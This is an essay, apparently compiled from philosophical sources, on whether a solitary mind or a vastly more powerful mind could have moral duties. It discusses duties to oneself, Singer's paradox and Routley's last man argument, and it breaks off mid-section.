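# Morality for a lone mind and for a far more powerful mind

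## What exactly is being asked, and which distinctions decide the answer?

Ethics is the study of right and wrong, good and bad, and what people owe one another. Its standard examples involve several people of roughly similar power, who can help or hurt each other, complain and retaliate. Two thought experiments remove some of these conditions to test how much of morality depends on them.

In the first thought experiment, a *lone mind* is the only conscious being that exists. It has no one else to help, harm or answer to, and the question is whether anything it did could still be right or wrong. In the second, a *dominant mind* is so much more powerful than every other mind that none of them can resist it, punish it or give it any useful help. The question is whether its moral concern for the others would shrink, grow or stay much like ours.

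Nobody can hold either a lone mind or a far more powerful mind to account, but only the powerful mind has others it could harm. Suppose everyone in a world of a million people disappears except one. The survivor is the only one left whose suffering could count, and everyone to whom it ever made a promise is gone. Now suppose the others return, but the survivor has become so powerful that nothing they do can affect it. They can suffer, and it has promises to them again, but they cannot punish it for ignoring them. An argument that morality lapses when there is nobody to hurt therefore does not apply to the powerful mind, while an argument that morality rests on fear of punishment applies to both, since nobody can punish a lone mind either.

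The argument from fear is old. In Plato's *Republic*, the ring of Gyges makes its wearer invisible, so he can steal and kill without being caught. Bloomfield (2019), in *Moral Point of View*, explains that the story challenges morality because many people might find no reason to be moral if they did not fear punishment. A dominant mind does not need the ring, because it can do such things openly, whether or not they are wrong for it.

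There is also a difference between what such a mind would do and what it would have reason to do. Many philosophers expect the two to go together in a rational being. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality*, very few of those who believe in moral truths think a rational person could see that morality requires something and ask "So what?". One exception is Bernard Gert, who held that it is always rational to act morally but not always irrational to decline.

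### The codes that people hold and the codes that bind them

"Morality" is the hardest word in either question. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives it two senses. In the descriptive sense, a morality is a code of conduct that a group endorses or an individual accepts. In the normative sense, morality is the code that all rational people would endorse under specified conditions, whether or not anyone has endorsed it.

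The descriptive sense is very permissive. Bloomfield sets out a test, taken from William Frankena, that counts a person's principles as a morality if they specify what ought to be the case and the person treats them as the final authority. Gandhi's principles pass, and so do Hitler's. The principles must also make sense as something to live by, so Philippa Foot's example of a man who thinks it good to clasp his hands three times an hour fails. A lone mind that resolved to prove a theorem a day, and let nothing override the resolution, would presumably pass.

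Spielthenner, in *The Nature of Morality*, sets a narrower test. A being has a morality if and only if attitudes of others are relevant to it as such, and not merely as means to its own ends. Even the only living being in the universe could have a morality if it believed that others existed and it cared about what they wanted. Spielthenner compares this being to someone who opens a window because she thinks her house-plants are suffering in the stale air, a belief that counts against her rationality but not her morality.

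So whether a lone mind could *have* a morality is a question about its psychology, and it isn't very hard to answer on either test. The hard question is about morality in the normative sense: whether there is anything the lone mind ought to do, regardless of the code it has adopted.

A definition can settle that question too soon. Spielthenner argues that we should keep "morality" for conduct that takes others into account. First, if the word covered everything that belongs to a good and rational life, "Why be moral?" would mean "Why should we do what, all things considered, we should do?", and it plainly means more than that. Second, people become moral models through their commitment to others, never through skill at making themselves happy. Both arguments have some force about the English word. But someone who accepts them can still ask, without using the word "moral", whether the lone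 mind ought to do anything. Bloomfield warns that the meaning of the word may be enough to show that a frog's point of view is not the moral one, but that we should not build substantial principles into the word based on its meaning alone.

### Four things that "morality" may mean

Even within the normative sense, people who ask about morality may have any of four things in mind.

Some people use "morality" to mean *rules for living together*. The psychologist Joshua Greene describes it as a set of adaptations that let otherwise selfish individuals gain from cooperating, and Oliver Curry as a collection of solutions to recurrent problems of cooperation and conflict. Since many actual moral codes do nothing for cooperation, the Stanford entry suggests that such definitions often state what the theorist thinks morality ought to do. Philosophers have said so more openly. Stephen Toulmin took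 the goal to be social harmony, and Kurt Baier defined the moral point of view by the "we" of a group. If morality is rules for living together, a lone mind has nobody to live with, and a dominant mind may have little need of rules, which is close to what David Hume concluded about justice between the powerful and the powerless.

However, the way such a theory treats sanctions matters. A *public system*, in Gert's sense, is a system of norms that everyone subject to it can know and that none of them would be irrational to follow. The encyclopedia suggests that morality is the one public system that no rational person can quit, meaning that a person who breaks its norms remains *legitimately* liable to sanction. Others cannot in practice sanction a dominant mind, because they cannot reach it, but their weakness does not settle whether it could deserve a sanction.

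Others mean *duties owed to someone*, or directed duties. If I owe you a repayment and keep the money, I have done something wrong and I have also wronged *you*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* treats this as the mark of non-utilitarian views. On those views, reasons to act for a being's sake may conflict with the best overall result. In its standard case, we may not kill one person to save several. Even when something grave enough overrides the duty, there is still reason to regret what happened. Stephen Darwall ties the moral point of view to people's equal standing to make claims on one another. Nobody can make a claim on a lone mind, unless it can make one on itself. A dominant mind still shares the world with others, but it is hard to say whether they keep their standing to make claims once they have no power to enforce them.

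A third meaning is *reasons to promote what is good*. Utilitarians judge acts by the welfare that results, adding up each being's pleasures and pains and looking for the largest total. They can also say that we owe it to each being to count its interests properly, but their view does not require this. The calculation can include just one being, so a lone mind's own welfare seems to be enough. John Stuart Mill's definition of morality as the rules whose observance would secure a happy existence as far as possible seems to cover a solitary life, yet the Stanford entry lists him with Thomas Hobbes among those who limit morality to behaviour that directly or indirectly affects others. The dominant mind's power changes how much welfare it can bring about, but does not obviously change whose welfare is counted.

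Finally, there are *ideals of character*. Elizabeth Anscombe and Bernard Williams were suspicious of the idea of a moral code, and philosophers who agree with them would rather ask what the virtues are and what it is to live well. Immanuel Kant did believe in a moral law, but his ethics, read broadly, includes a duty to develop one's talents, which a person could neglect without hurting anybody. A lone mind could be lazy, self-deceiving or cowardly, but it is harder to see how it could be generous or mean. A dominant mind could be any of these. If it spares the weak only because cruelty would spoil its character, though, it isn't acting for their sake, and this limitation of ideals of character matters more for a dominant mind than for a lone one.

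An example shows how the four differ. Suppose a dominant mind promises a villager to spend an afternoon mending her roof, then secretly spends it curing a disease in the next valley. No rule of village life breaks down, because nobody finds out. The cure does more good than mending the roof would have. The villager still has a complaint, if complaints of that kind exist, and someone who cares about character will want to know what sort of mind breaks its promises so easily. Asking whether the mind acted "morally" raises several questions at once unless we say which of these we mean.

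### Who acts, who counts, and what it is to matter

A *moral agent* is a being that can act for moral reasons and be held to them. A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally in their own right. An ordinary adult is both, while a dog is usually thought to be only a patient. *Moral Status* defines the second idea formally: a being has moral status if and only if it has interests, moral agents have obligations about how they treat it, and those obligations are based on its interests. Paintings and cars have no interests, so they have no moral status, even though it would be wrong to slash somebody's painting.

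If a world contains only one mind, that mind must be both moral agent and moral patient for both roles to be filled. A solitary animal in pain would be a patient in a world without agents, and Stairs (2019), answering a reader's question about moral objectivity, says that no live moral issues arise in a world whose creatures can feel but cannot reflect. The more interesting case is a lone mind that can feel, reflect and choose.

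That case may seem strange partly because of how we think about morality. The psychologist Kurt Gray and his co-authors propose that people use a template with two roles, an agent who intends something and a patient who suffers. The encyclopedia adds that such a template describes how we think, not what morality is. Our template for a dog includes four legs, for example, but a dog with three is still a dog. If Gray is right, most people will at first see a world with a single being in it as non-moral, but that impression is weak evidence about whether it is.

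"Matter" is ambiguous too. Something can *matter to someone*, as a lost letter matters to the person waiting for it. Or it can *matter, full stop*, making the world better or worse whether or not it is important to anyone. Korsgaard (2022), in *Precis of fellow creatures*, denies that anything matters in the second sense. She holds that goodness and importance are "tethered", so that whatever is good is good for someone and whatever is important is important to someone. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her book *Fellow Creatures* calls the kind of importance she rejects "free-floating". It explains that, without a neutral point of view from which to compare them, the claim that human beings are more important than other animals makes almost no sense. The same reasoning would apply to a claim that a dominant mind is more important than the creatures below it.

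In the lone mind's world, the two senses are hard to tell apart in practice, because there is only one point of view and a pain that matters to the sufferer matters to everyone there is. The difference is clearer in the dominant mind's world, where the villagers' pain can matter to them without mattering to the dominant mind. If their pain also matters full stop, the dominant mind seems to have a reason to care about it regardless of its own feelings. If importance is always tethered, somebody has to explain how the pain's importance to the villagers gives the dominant mind a reason to care. Korsgaard thinks that we have obligations to the other animals, so she does not think tethering rules out such an explanation.

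### Four views of moral truth

All of this leaves open what makes a moral claim true, if anything does. The rival views are easiest to compare by applying each to the same claim, that a lone mind ought to end its pain. The mind could end the pain at once with no downside, but it lets the pain go on for a year for no reason.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes the minimal version of *moral realism* as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. The stronger version, which is at stake in these two cases, adds that they are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, remarks that agreeing that an action is right no more makes it right than agreeing that a bomb is safe makes it safe. If the claim about the pain is true in this sense, it stays true even if the only mind there is disagrees.

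*Constructivism* is the view that moral truths are fixed by what follows from the standpoint of beings who value things. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) start from Sharon Street's formula, on which a normative claim is true if it follows from the practical point of view. For Street, this is the point of view of a particular valuer, so the lone mind ought to end the pain if its own values commit it to doing so. Kantian constructivists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) describes them, appeal to what rational agency as such requires, so on their view a taste for pain would not settle whether the mind ought to end it.

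*Error theorists* agree with realists that moral claims are meant to state facts, but deny that any such facts exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares the error theorist to an atheist, who takes religious assertions at face value but thinks nothing in the world makes them true. If error theory is right, it is untrue that the lone mind morally ought to end its pain, and also untrue that torture in a crowded city is wrong.

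*Expressivism*, the best-known form of non-cognitivism, holds that moral claims express emotions or take a stand for or against something, rather than report facts. When we say that the lone mind ought to end its pain, we express our own opposition to letting the pain continue, and if the lone mind said the same, it would be expressing its own opposition.

These views differ in how much the number of minds matters. For an error theorist, it makes no difference. For a constructivist like Street, it matters a good deal whose standpoint is in question, and the lone mind's world has only one. A realist can allow moral truths even in a world with nobody in it. Stairs does so by making them conditional, so that before any thinking being existed, it was already true that if there were creatures like us, it would be wrong for them to be cruel to one another. But realism alone doesn't settle whether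 moral truths concern living together, directed duties, the good or character, and at first sight the cases of the lone mind and the far more powerful mind threaten these unequally.

| Meaning of "morality" | Lone mind | Dominant mind |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for living together | Seems threatened: there is nobody to live with | Seems threatened: it can do without the others' cooperation |
| Duties owed to someone | Seems threatened, unless a being can owe something to itself | Those with claims remain, but they cannot enforce them |
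| Reasons to promote what is good | Seems safe, if its own welfare counts | Seems safe: there is as much welfare at stake as before, or more |
| Ideals of character | Seems partly threatened: no room for generosity, some for courage or honesty with oneself | Seems safe, though it may not protect the weak for their own sake |

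## Could a being that is alone owe anything to itself?

Some philosophers think a lone mind faces no moral questions, because morality begins only when people can affect one another. Kurt Baier took this view in *The Moral Point of View* (1958). Shouler (2007), in *Are There Moral Obligations to Oneself?*, quotes Baier's claim that a solitary person could reason about what to do only from self-interest, and that people who live by themselves and cannot affect one another may, morally speaking, do anything. He thought morality would be pointless in "a world of Robinson Crusoes". Baier was imagining many people, each out of reach of the rest, but the same reasoning applies to a single mind that exists alone.

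On Baier's analysis, an obligation has a partner (the person one owes it to), a ground (what brought it about) and a content (what one has to do). It arises when something upsets the usual relation between two people, in which neither has a claim on the other, and the partner is entitled to complain until one fulfils it. Baier thought it absurd to speak of upsetting one's relation with oneself, or of complaining that one had failed to put it right. He also explained why people might think they owe things to themselves. A man who promises his wife to look after his health owes it to her, but because he gets the benefit, it is natural to say that he owes it to himself.

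Ayn Rand, the novelist who founded the philosophy of Objectivism, held almost the opposite view. John Galt, the hero of her *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), says that a man would need morality most on a desert island, and ridicules people who think he would need none there. Galt'sView rests on the fact that a castaway cannot shift the consequences of his mistakes onto anyone else. If he eats his seed today, he will have no harvest tomorrow.

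Much of this dispute is about what "morality" means. Baier would probably have agreed that a castaway who eats his seed is a fool, and Rand, who defined morality as a code of values to guide a person's choices, did not need to show that the castaway owes anything to anybody. Bloomfield (2008), in *Morality and Self-Interest*, distinguishes a social conception of morality, which starts from how one ought to behave towards others, from a "Socratic" one, which starts from how one ought to live. A castaway may face many moral questions on the Socratic conception but none on the social one. Bloomfield adds that philosophers often adopt one or the other without reflection and then talk past each other.

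W. D. Falk's *Morality, Self, and Others* (1963), which Bloomfield reprints in full, is the best guide to what remains once we set the word "moral" aside. It opens with a dialogue between two characters called In and Out. Out cannot conceive of a castaway having moral duties on an island with no other people or animals. In thinks that we have commitments to ourselves as well as to others, but he concedes that the disagreement may be only verbal and offers to let Out keep the word "moral". He denies, however, that a commitment with personal grounds must therefore be weaker. If "doctor" means someone with a medical degree, then lay analysts aren't doctors, but it doesn't follow that they cannot cure anyone. Likewise, if we reserve "moral" for what we ought to do on account of others, we still have to find out how firmly a person alone is committed to anything.

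Falk grants that commitments to oneself usually depend on what one wants. Someone who ought to save for a comfortable old age because they want one might lose that reason if they stopped wanting it, but they ought to save for their children whether or not they care about them. Falk denies that this difference always holds, because people can be as unreasonably indifferent to their own good as to anyone else's, and then they ought to care about it whether they feel like it or not. He also thinks that one commitment comes before all others, including social ones: to live without evading reasons or deceiving oneself. The reason for it is personal, since someone who abandons it disintegrates as a person. A lone mind could deceive itself as thoroughly as anyone, so this commitment would still hold if everyone else were gone.

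Out has one more reply, which Falk takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Out says there may well be things that a man on a desert island *ought* to do, but he has no *obligation* to do them, because obligations come from public rules and other people's claims. So even if Falk is right about what the lone mind ought to do, it may not owe anything to itself.

### Singer's paradox

Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that the very idea of a duty to oneself is contradictory. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out his three premises:

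1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

Suppose that A has a duty to himself. Then he has a right against himself, so he can give up that right and release himself from the duty. But nobody can release himself, so A cannot have had the duty.

The premises seem plausible when they concern two people. If you owe me $5 for a coffee, I have a right to the money, and I can release you by saying that the coffee is on me. You cannot release yourself by deciding that you would rather not pay. Singer thought this essential to obligations, which is reasonable because a debt you could cancel whenever you liked would not bind you.

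The argument is older than Singer. Thomas Hobbes held that a sovereign is not subject to the civil laws, because he can repeal any law that troubles him. "He that is bound to himself only is not bound", Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651). Immanuel Kant argued that if the "I" that imposes an obligation and the "I" that is under it are the same in the same sense, the first could always release the second, and a duty to oneself would be a contradiction. Kant still believed in such duties, and counted the wanton destruction of beautiful nature as a breach of one. He answered that a person imposes the obligation as a free and rational being and is under it as a creature with senses and inclinations. Muñoz objects that when one part of a person owes something to another part, no person strictly owes anything to anyone.

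Singer did not deny that people have duties *about* themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, you promise a friend to stop wearing tacky hats. The duty is about what you wear, but you owe it to your friend. Philosophers have reinterpreted many supposed duties to oneself as duties to others in this way. A surgeon should exercise her hands for the sake of her patients, and Aristotle held that suicide is an injustice to the state. A lone mind has nobody else to owe anything to, so it must owe things to itself, have duties that it owes to nobody, or have no duties at all.

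### A pleasure now and a pain later

Suppose the lone mind can have an hour of great pleasure today, but this will cause it a month of severe pain next year. It knows this, it will still exist next year, and no other being will ever exist. If it takes the pleasure, most people would call the choice stupid, and Singer could agree. Whether the mind has also wronged itself depends on whether we can reject one of his premises.

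Most defenders of duties to oneself accept that nobody can release himself from them, and conclude that nobody can waive these duties at all. They borrow Kant's distinction between *juridical* and *non-juridical* duties. Juridical duties concern outward acts, and other people can demand and enforce them. If you owe me money under a contract, I can sue you for it or release you from the debt. Non-juridical duties concern caring about the right things for the right reasons. I cannot sue you for failing to love your neighbours, and your neighbours cannot release you from that duty, because they cannot stop mattering at will. If the lone mind's own pain matters in this way, the mind cannot release itself from its duty by agreeing to suffer.

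Kant may not have thought that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he once claimed in his lectures that duties to oneself have nothing to do with well-being. He would probably have objected less to the pain than to the mind treating itself as a mere means to pleasure. Alison Hills and Samuel Kahn, who write in the same tradition, think our susceptibility to pain is enough to give us a duty to look after ourselves. On their view, the lone mind has plainly failed in that duty.

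Muñoz doubts that non-juridical duties are really duties, because we can normally demand that people do their duty, whereas these are more like good advice about what to value and why. By contrast, Jens Timmermann's *Kantian Duties to the Self Explained and Defended* (2006) maintains that we cannot make sense of morality without duties to the self, and that these essentially involve only the agent. If so, Baier's Crusoes could have duties without ever meeting. The mind's being alone poses little problem for a Kantian, because nobody else could have enforced its non-juridical duties even if it had company. But a Kantian still has to explain why the pain's importance *obliges* the mind to refuse the pleasure, rather than just giving it an excellent reason to refuse. Among people, someone's standing to demand an act often marks that difference, but no one else will ever make a demand on the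 lone mind.

Paul Schofield thinks that a person can make the demand on herself from another time. He assumes that she remains one person throughout her life, but her *perspective* changes with her feelings, ends and interests. Next year, in severe pain, the lone mind could legitimately demand that it should have refused the pleasure. It cannot waive that demand today, because it does not yet have the perspective from which the demand comes. So it owes itself something it cannot cancel, and it wrongs itself by taking the pleasure.

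The example suits Schofield well, but small changes to it cause problems for his view. Suppose that the lone mind instead accepts a month of pain next year to avoid ten years of worse pain afterwards. This seems sensible, and Muñoz gives a more familiar case: he lets a dentist take out his crooked wisdom teeth to spare himself worse trouble later. Yet we usually may not operate on unwilling people, even for their own good, and on Schofield's view the mind's later self is in some ways like an unwilling person. Schofield replies that he has left open how much harm people may do to their later selves. Schaab argues in *Binding Oneself* that Schofield cannot leave this open, because he has to explain why we may do so much more to ourselves than to others.

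Schaab also doubts that later selves can ever waive their claims. When the pain comes, the lone mind might judge that the pleasure was worth it, but by then it has already made the choice, and waiving a claim afterwards does not seem to make the earlier act right. Schaab worries, too, that our choices affect what we later care about. If I play video games today and miss a deadline, I may regret missing it, but I would have stopped caring about the deadline if I had done the work. It is therefore hard to say that playing set back my later interests. This worry applies less to pain, since severe pain will presumably be bad for the lone mind whatever else it comes to care about.

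Schofield's view has the advantage of finding someone with a complaint even in a world with one mind, but it requires the later perspective to exist. If the mind chose to end its existence painlessly tonight, it would never occupy a perspective from which to object, so it is hard to see how the mind could owe itself continued life, however good its future would be. Schofield would also have to explain what makes a demand legitimate when nobody could ever act on it. The mind in pain can resent what it did a year ago, but it can do nothing about it, and no bystander will ever take its side.

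Muñoz rejects Singer's claim that nobody can release himself. He starts from G. A. Cohen's answer to Hobbes, which is that a sovereign who can repeal a law is subject to it until he does repeal it. Muñoz also translates Hobbes's thought that a man is free if he can be free when he likes into deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission:

◊◊p → ◊p

The diamond means "it is permissible that", so the formula means that whatever we may make permissible is already permissible. But there are counterexamples. I may ask my neighbour to let me ride her bike, and if she agrees I may ride it, but that doesn't mean I may ride it without asking. Similarly, the lone mind could be free to release itself from a duty and still have the duty until it does.

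However, a duty that one can cancel so easily may give one no reason to comply. Muñoz accepts this because of a principle he calls *Stability*, which says that the force of a reason against doing something cannot depend on my not doing it. A consideration that disappears as soon as I decide to act against it could never have persuaded me. He thinks some duties to other people are also like this. If I have promised you a lift from the airport and know that you would gladly release me, the promise gives me a reason not to abandon you without asking, but no reason to drive to the airport when I could ask. Schaab disagrees about the airport, because the duty ends if I phone and you release me, but not just because I fail to turn up.

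On Muñoz's view, a lone mind that knowingly takes the pleasure consents to the pain, so it waives its duty to itself and does itself no wrong. But he allows that some duties may be too important to waive for trivial reasons. Torturing someone for fun would wrong them even if they consented, and the same could be true of gross and pointless harm to oneself. A month of severe pain for an hour's pleasure might well be such a harm. Muñoz admits that he has no theory of why we cannot waive these duties.

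A waivable duty that gives the mind no reason to refuse the pleasure might still justify refusing to make a sacrifice for someone else. In later work, which Schaab discusses, Muñoz imagines that Amanda could save a stranger by crushing her own arm. She may decline, and she can defend herself by citing her right against herself not to be harmed. Schaab thinks this defence is circular, since Amanda keeps the right only because she is unwilling to waive it. Even if the defence succeeds, it doesn't help a lone mind, which has nobody to save and will never have to defend itself to anyone.

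If duties to oneself are to matter in a world with one mind, releasing oneself from them must take more than choosing to act against them. Yuliya Kanygina argues that it does. Her example is Linda, a diabetic who craves cake and tells herself that a piece or two can do no harm. Linda acts out of weakness and negligence, so she does not validly release herself, and her guilt afterwards seems appropriate. On this view, the lone mind wrongs itself if it takes the pleasure impulsively, but not if it has thought carefully about the pain it will feel next year and still wants the pleasure. That is plausible for many ordinary choices, but less so here, because the pain will be just as bad either way.

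### Is the lone mind merely imprudent?

Singer thought that people speak metaphorically when they talk of owing things to themselves. On his reading, saying that the lone mind owes it to itself to refuse the pleasure is an emphatic way of saying that it has a right to refuse and would be foolish not to. Shouler compares a life of solitary contemplation with one spent taking every drug available, and doubts that anyone could seriously think the two morally equivalent. But Singer can say that the second life is much worse and very foolish, so the comparison does not show that the drug-taker owes himself anything.

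Falk would call the lone mind's mistake intemperance rather than imprudence. He uses "prudent" to mean playing safe, but someone who refuses a drink that is certain to ruin him is doing more than avoiding a risk, and the Greeks called that virtue temperance. The pain in our example is also certain, so the mind lacks temperance. This corrects the name of the mistake but doesn't show that the mind has wronged itself.

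Whether the mind cares about its future matters more. If it does, it has made a bad bargain by its own standards, and we can explain its mistake without mentioning duties. Suppose instead that it does not care what happens to it next year. If prudence is only a matter of getting what one wants, the mind has made no mistake. Anyone who thinks it should still have refused must hold, with Falk, that it ought to care about its own later pain whether it does or not. Because that claim applies to the mind regardless of its wishes, it looks a good deal like a moral one. Baier could still refuse to call it moral, but then the dispute with him really would be verbal.

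Even so, it would not follow that the mind owes anything to itself. If it did, it would have a complaint against itself when the pain began, and could resent its earlier choice and feel guilty about it as well as regret it. People do react like this. Schaab describes a painter, Francis, who destroys his masterpiece because his brother ridicules it, and then blames himself. Schaab argues that this blame makes sense only if Francis had conclusive reason not to destroy the painting, which counts against Muñoz's idea that some duties give no reasons. But people learn to blame and apologise by living with others, and they may just be applying the habit to themselves. If a lone mind felt bitter regret but no guilt, it is hard to say what it would have failed to understand. The case that it ought to have refused the pleasure is therefore much stronger than the case that it wronged itself by accepting.

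### Would a solitary perfect being lack love?

A lone mind that does nothing wrong might still fall short of perfection. Richard of St Victor, a twelfth-century theologian, argued in *On the Trinity* that perfect goodness must include charity, and that charity is love of another, so a being that loves only itself lacks it. He concluded that God cannot be a single person. Created beings could not fully deserve such love, so there must be a second divine person to receive it, and a third with whom the two can share their love. Richard Swinburne, a contemporary philosopher, defends a similar argument in *The Christian God* (1994). He argues that love involves sharing with someone else and cooperating with them to benefit a third, so a perfectly good divine being would bring about others to love.

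One reply is that being loving is a disposition, which a being can have even with no one to love. A firefighter who never gets called to a fire may still be brave, because she would act bravely if she were called. Similarly, a solitary being could be perfectly loving if it would love anyone else who existed.

This answers the argument if perfection is a matter of character. It works less well if love is valuable as something two beings do together, since Swinburne's version relies on the value of actually sharing, not just being ready to share. A lone mind that cannot create anyone else would then lack a great good through no fault of its own. One that can create others would have a reason to do so. But if it stayed alone, it would wrong no one by withholding its love, since the companions it could have made would never exist.

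## Could a lone mind do wrong in a world where nothing else can feel?

A lone mind may still have forests, rivers and paintings around it. If it destroyed them all, no other being would suffer, and the mind might not suffer either. Many people think this would still be wrong. If they are right, a lone mind can do wrong even if it takes good care of itself.

### The last man and the freedom principle

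The environmental philosopher Richard Routley (later Richard Sylvan) gave the best-known version of this thought in a 1973 paper. In it, the last man has survived the collapse of the world system and does his best to eliminate every living thing, animal or plant. We can suppose he does it painlessly.

Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, reconstructs the argument. Routley aimed it at what he called the *freedom principle*, on which people should be able to do what they wish as long as they do not harm others and are not likely to harm themselves irreparably. The last man keeps to both conditions, at least if "others" means other people, or if an animal has to suffer to be harmed. The argument then has two premises and a conclusion:

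1. If the freedom principle is true, the last man may destroy every living thing.
2. He may not destroy every living thing.
3. So the freedom principle is false.

Routley thought that this principle was at the core of Western ethics, and concluded that we need a new, environmental ethic. As Lamb points out, the 1973 paper doesn't mention intrinsic value, the value something has as an end in itself. Routley also didn't think that trees have rights, but he held that mutilating one can still be wrong. H. J. McCloskey had made a similar point in 1965, that if the last person in the universe had a duty to preserve a great painting, it would not be a duty *to* the painting. So a lone mind that burns a forest might do wrong without wronging anybody, and we don't need to find someone with a complaint, as we had to with duties to oneself.

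The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Routley supported mainly by describing the case. Readers may condemn the last man because they picture him as spiteful. To address this, Routley added a second example, in which radiation has left a large population unable to have children. These last people humanely kill the wild animals, farm all the arable land intensively, and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may do it to meet reasonable needs, or just to keep busy so that they worry less about extinction. Routley thought they still behave badly, but this is less obvious than in the first example, which suggests that the last man's apparent malice is part of why readers condemn him.

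### Taking the animals out

The last man shares the world with animals until he kills them, so he isn't a lone mind. When Routley wrote, few ethical theories paid much attention to harming animals. The Ethics Centre notes that Peter Singer has since developed a form of consequentialism partly to explain why animals matter, and that killing them wholesale would readily count as wrong under modern theories. Someone can therefore agree with Routley that the last man does wrong while believing that only beings that feel matter.

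There is some evidence that ordinary people's judgements depend on the animals. Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco (2022), in *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings explains the sense of moral duty*, surveyed 1,508 people in Singapore, matched to the population by age, gender, race, income and region. In the story, a war kills everyone except one human, who dies after setting a device to destroy all living things 1,000 months later. On average, participants rated their agreement that this was morally wrong at about 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7.

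The participants had also rated statements about what is valuable in itself. Belief in the value of organisms that can feel predicted their verdicts best, with a coefficient of 1.07 in its own regression. The coefficient was 0.97 for organisms that cannot feel and 0.92 for ecosystems. These are close enough that it would be a stretch to conclude that people cared only about the animals. But the animals die in both versions of the story, so we cannot learn from the survey what people would think of a world without them.

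To find out what remains, suppose instead that a lone mind lives on a planet with forests, rivers and canyons but no animals. Nothing else that can feel will ever evolve there or visit. The mind is about to die painlessly, and it can set a device to burn everything an hour after its death.

The forests may complicate the case. *Biocentrists* believe that every living thing has interests, such as an interest in its own life and health, whether or not it can feel. If they are right, the trees are moral patients too, and the lone mind harms them by burning them. Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, accepts that plants can thrive and die and that we talk about what is good for them. But he denies that they have interests in any morally relevant sense, because they do not desire, enjoy or suffer anything. We can avoid the dispute by replacing the forests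 with a canyon full of beautiful crystals, which has no interests on either view.

### Two worlds that nobody will ever see

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought the canyon would give us no reason to do anything. In *The Methods of Ethics* he wrote that nobody would consider it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He thought that when people call beauty objective, they usually mean that one standard of beauty holds for all minds, not that beauty exists without any mind. To explain why some people seem to care about beauty for its own sake, he argued that an artist can devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about the people who will look at them, even though the things would not be worth making if nobody ever could.

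G. E. Moore quoted these remarks in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replied that he did consider it rational. He asked his readers to imagine two worlds in which no human being has ever lived or ever can. One is the most beautiful they can imagine, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion, and the other is the ugliest, "one heap of filth". Moore thought it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that we should do what we could to produce it rather than the other. He held that if nothing better than beauty could come of our efforts, it would be our "positive duty" to make the world more beautiful.

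Moore admitted that we would hardly ever face such a choice, because our actions nearly always affect conscious beings, and some of those effects matter more. But the dying lone mind does face it, and if Moore's 1903 view was right, the mind ought to leave the canyon alone.

But even a small pleasure for the lone mind might outweigh that duty and justify destroying the canyon. Later in the same book, Lamb reports, Moore described the value of beauty that nobody is conscious of as "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of it. He then gave up even that negligible value. In *Ethics* (1912) he wrote that it seems as if nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. By 1942 he had stopped hedging and said that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience.

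Moore could change his mind about unseen beauty without changing it about beauty that people enjoy, because he had always held that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts. So the enjoyment of a beautiful canyon may be very valuable even if the canyon alone has no value. On his later view, a lone mind has good reason to look after the canyon while the mind can still enjoy it, and that reason ends when the mind dies.

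It is hard to say whether the earlier or later Moore was right, because his method is to imagine a thing existing by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. Hill points out that nature lovers and people prone to destroy nature will probably give different answers, and that intuition is a poor way to settle the dispute. Don Mannison, another early critic whom Lamb discusses, had the same worry about Routley. What could Routley say to someone who considers the last man carefully and sees nothing wrong? A survey would only show how many people agree.

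However, Sidgwick's side cannot win the argument by defining value in terms of minds. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, argue that a definition tying value to human beings is not a harmless abbreviation, because we already understand the word "value" and ordinary usage does not restrict it to humans. The same objection seems to apply to a definition that ties value to minds in general.

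### Crusoe burns his island

Midgley (1983), in *Duties concerning islands*, imagines Robinson Crusoe setting fire to his island before he sails away, because he would like to see it burn. She thinks we struggle to say what is wrong with this because we think of duties as arising from a contract between rational adults. She lists nineteen kinds of thing that cannot make such a contract, including the dead, children, animals, plants, works of art, rivers, ecosystems, oneself and God, and argues that we may still have duties concerning them.

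Her list is a good argument against inferring that without a contract there is no duty. An infant cannot agree to anything, yet nobody thinks we may do what we like to infants. But the items that make the argument convincing are mostly beings that feel or will feel. Someone who accepts duties to infants and dogs can still think a river is different because it cannot feel, and that is the only difference that matters in the lone mind's world. Crusoe's case also differs from the lone mind's, because he is leaving to join other people and someone else might land on the island later.

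Midgley gives another reason to distrust our indifference. Greek writers only occasionally criticised slavery, and until quite recently Christians did not ask whether eternal punishment is moral. She attributes such failures to inertia, which is very strong when it coincides with vested interest. Perhaps our lack of concern for crystals is a similar failure. But those who overlooked slavery were overlooking people who could suffer and object, whereas anything we are overlooking in the canyon has no point of view and so cannot correct us.

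### What the fire shows about the mind that lights it

If burning the canyon destroys nothing of value, the wrong might be in the mind that burns it. Immanuel Kant explained our duties about animals in roughly this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, he suggested that someone who is cruel to a dog may develop a character that makes them cruel to people too. These duties are *indirect* because they are about the dog but we do not owe them to the dog. This explanation fails for a lone mind, which will never meet any people.

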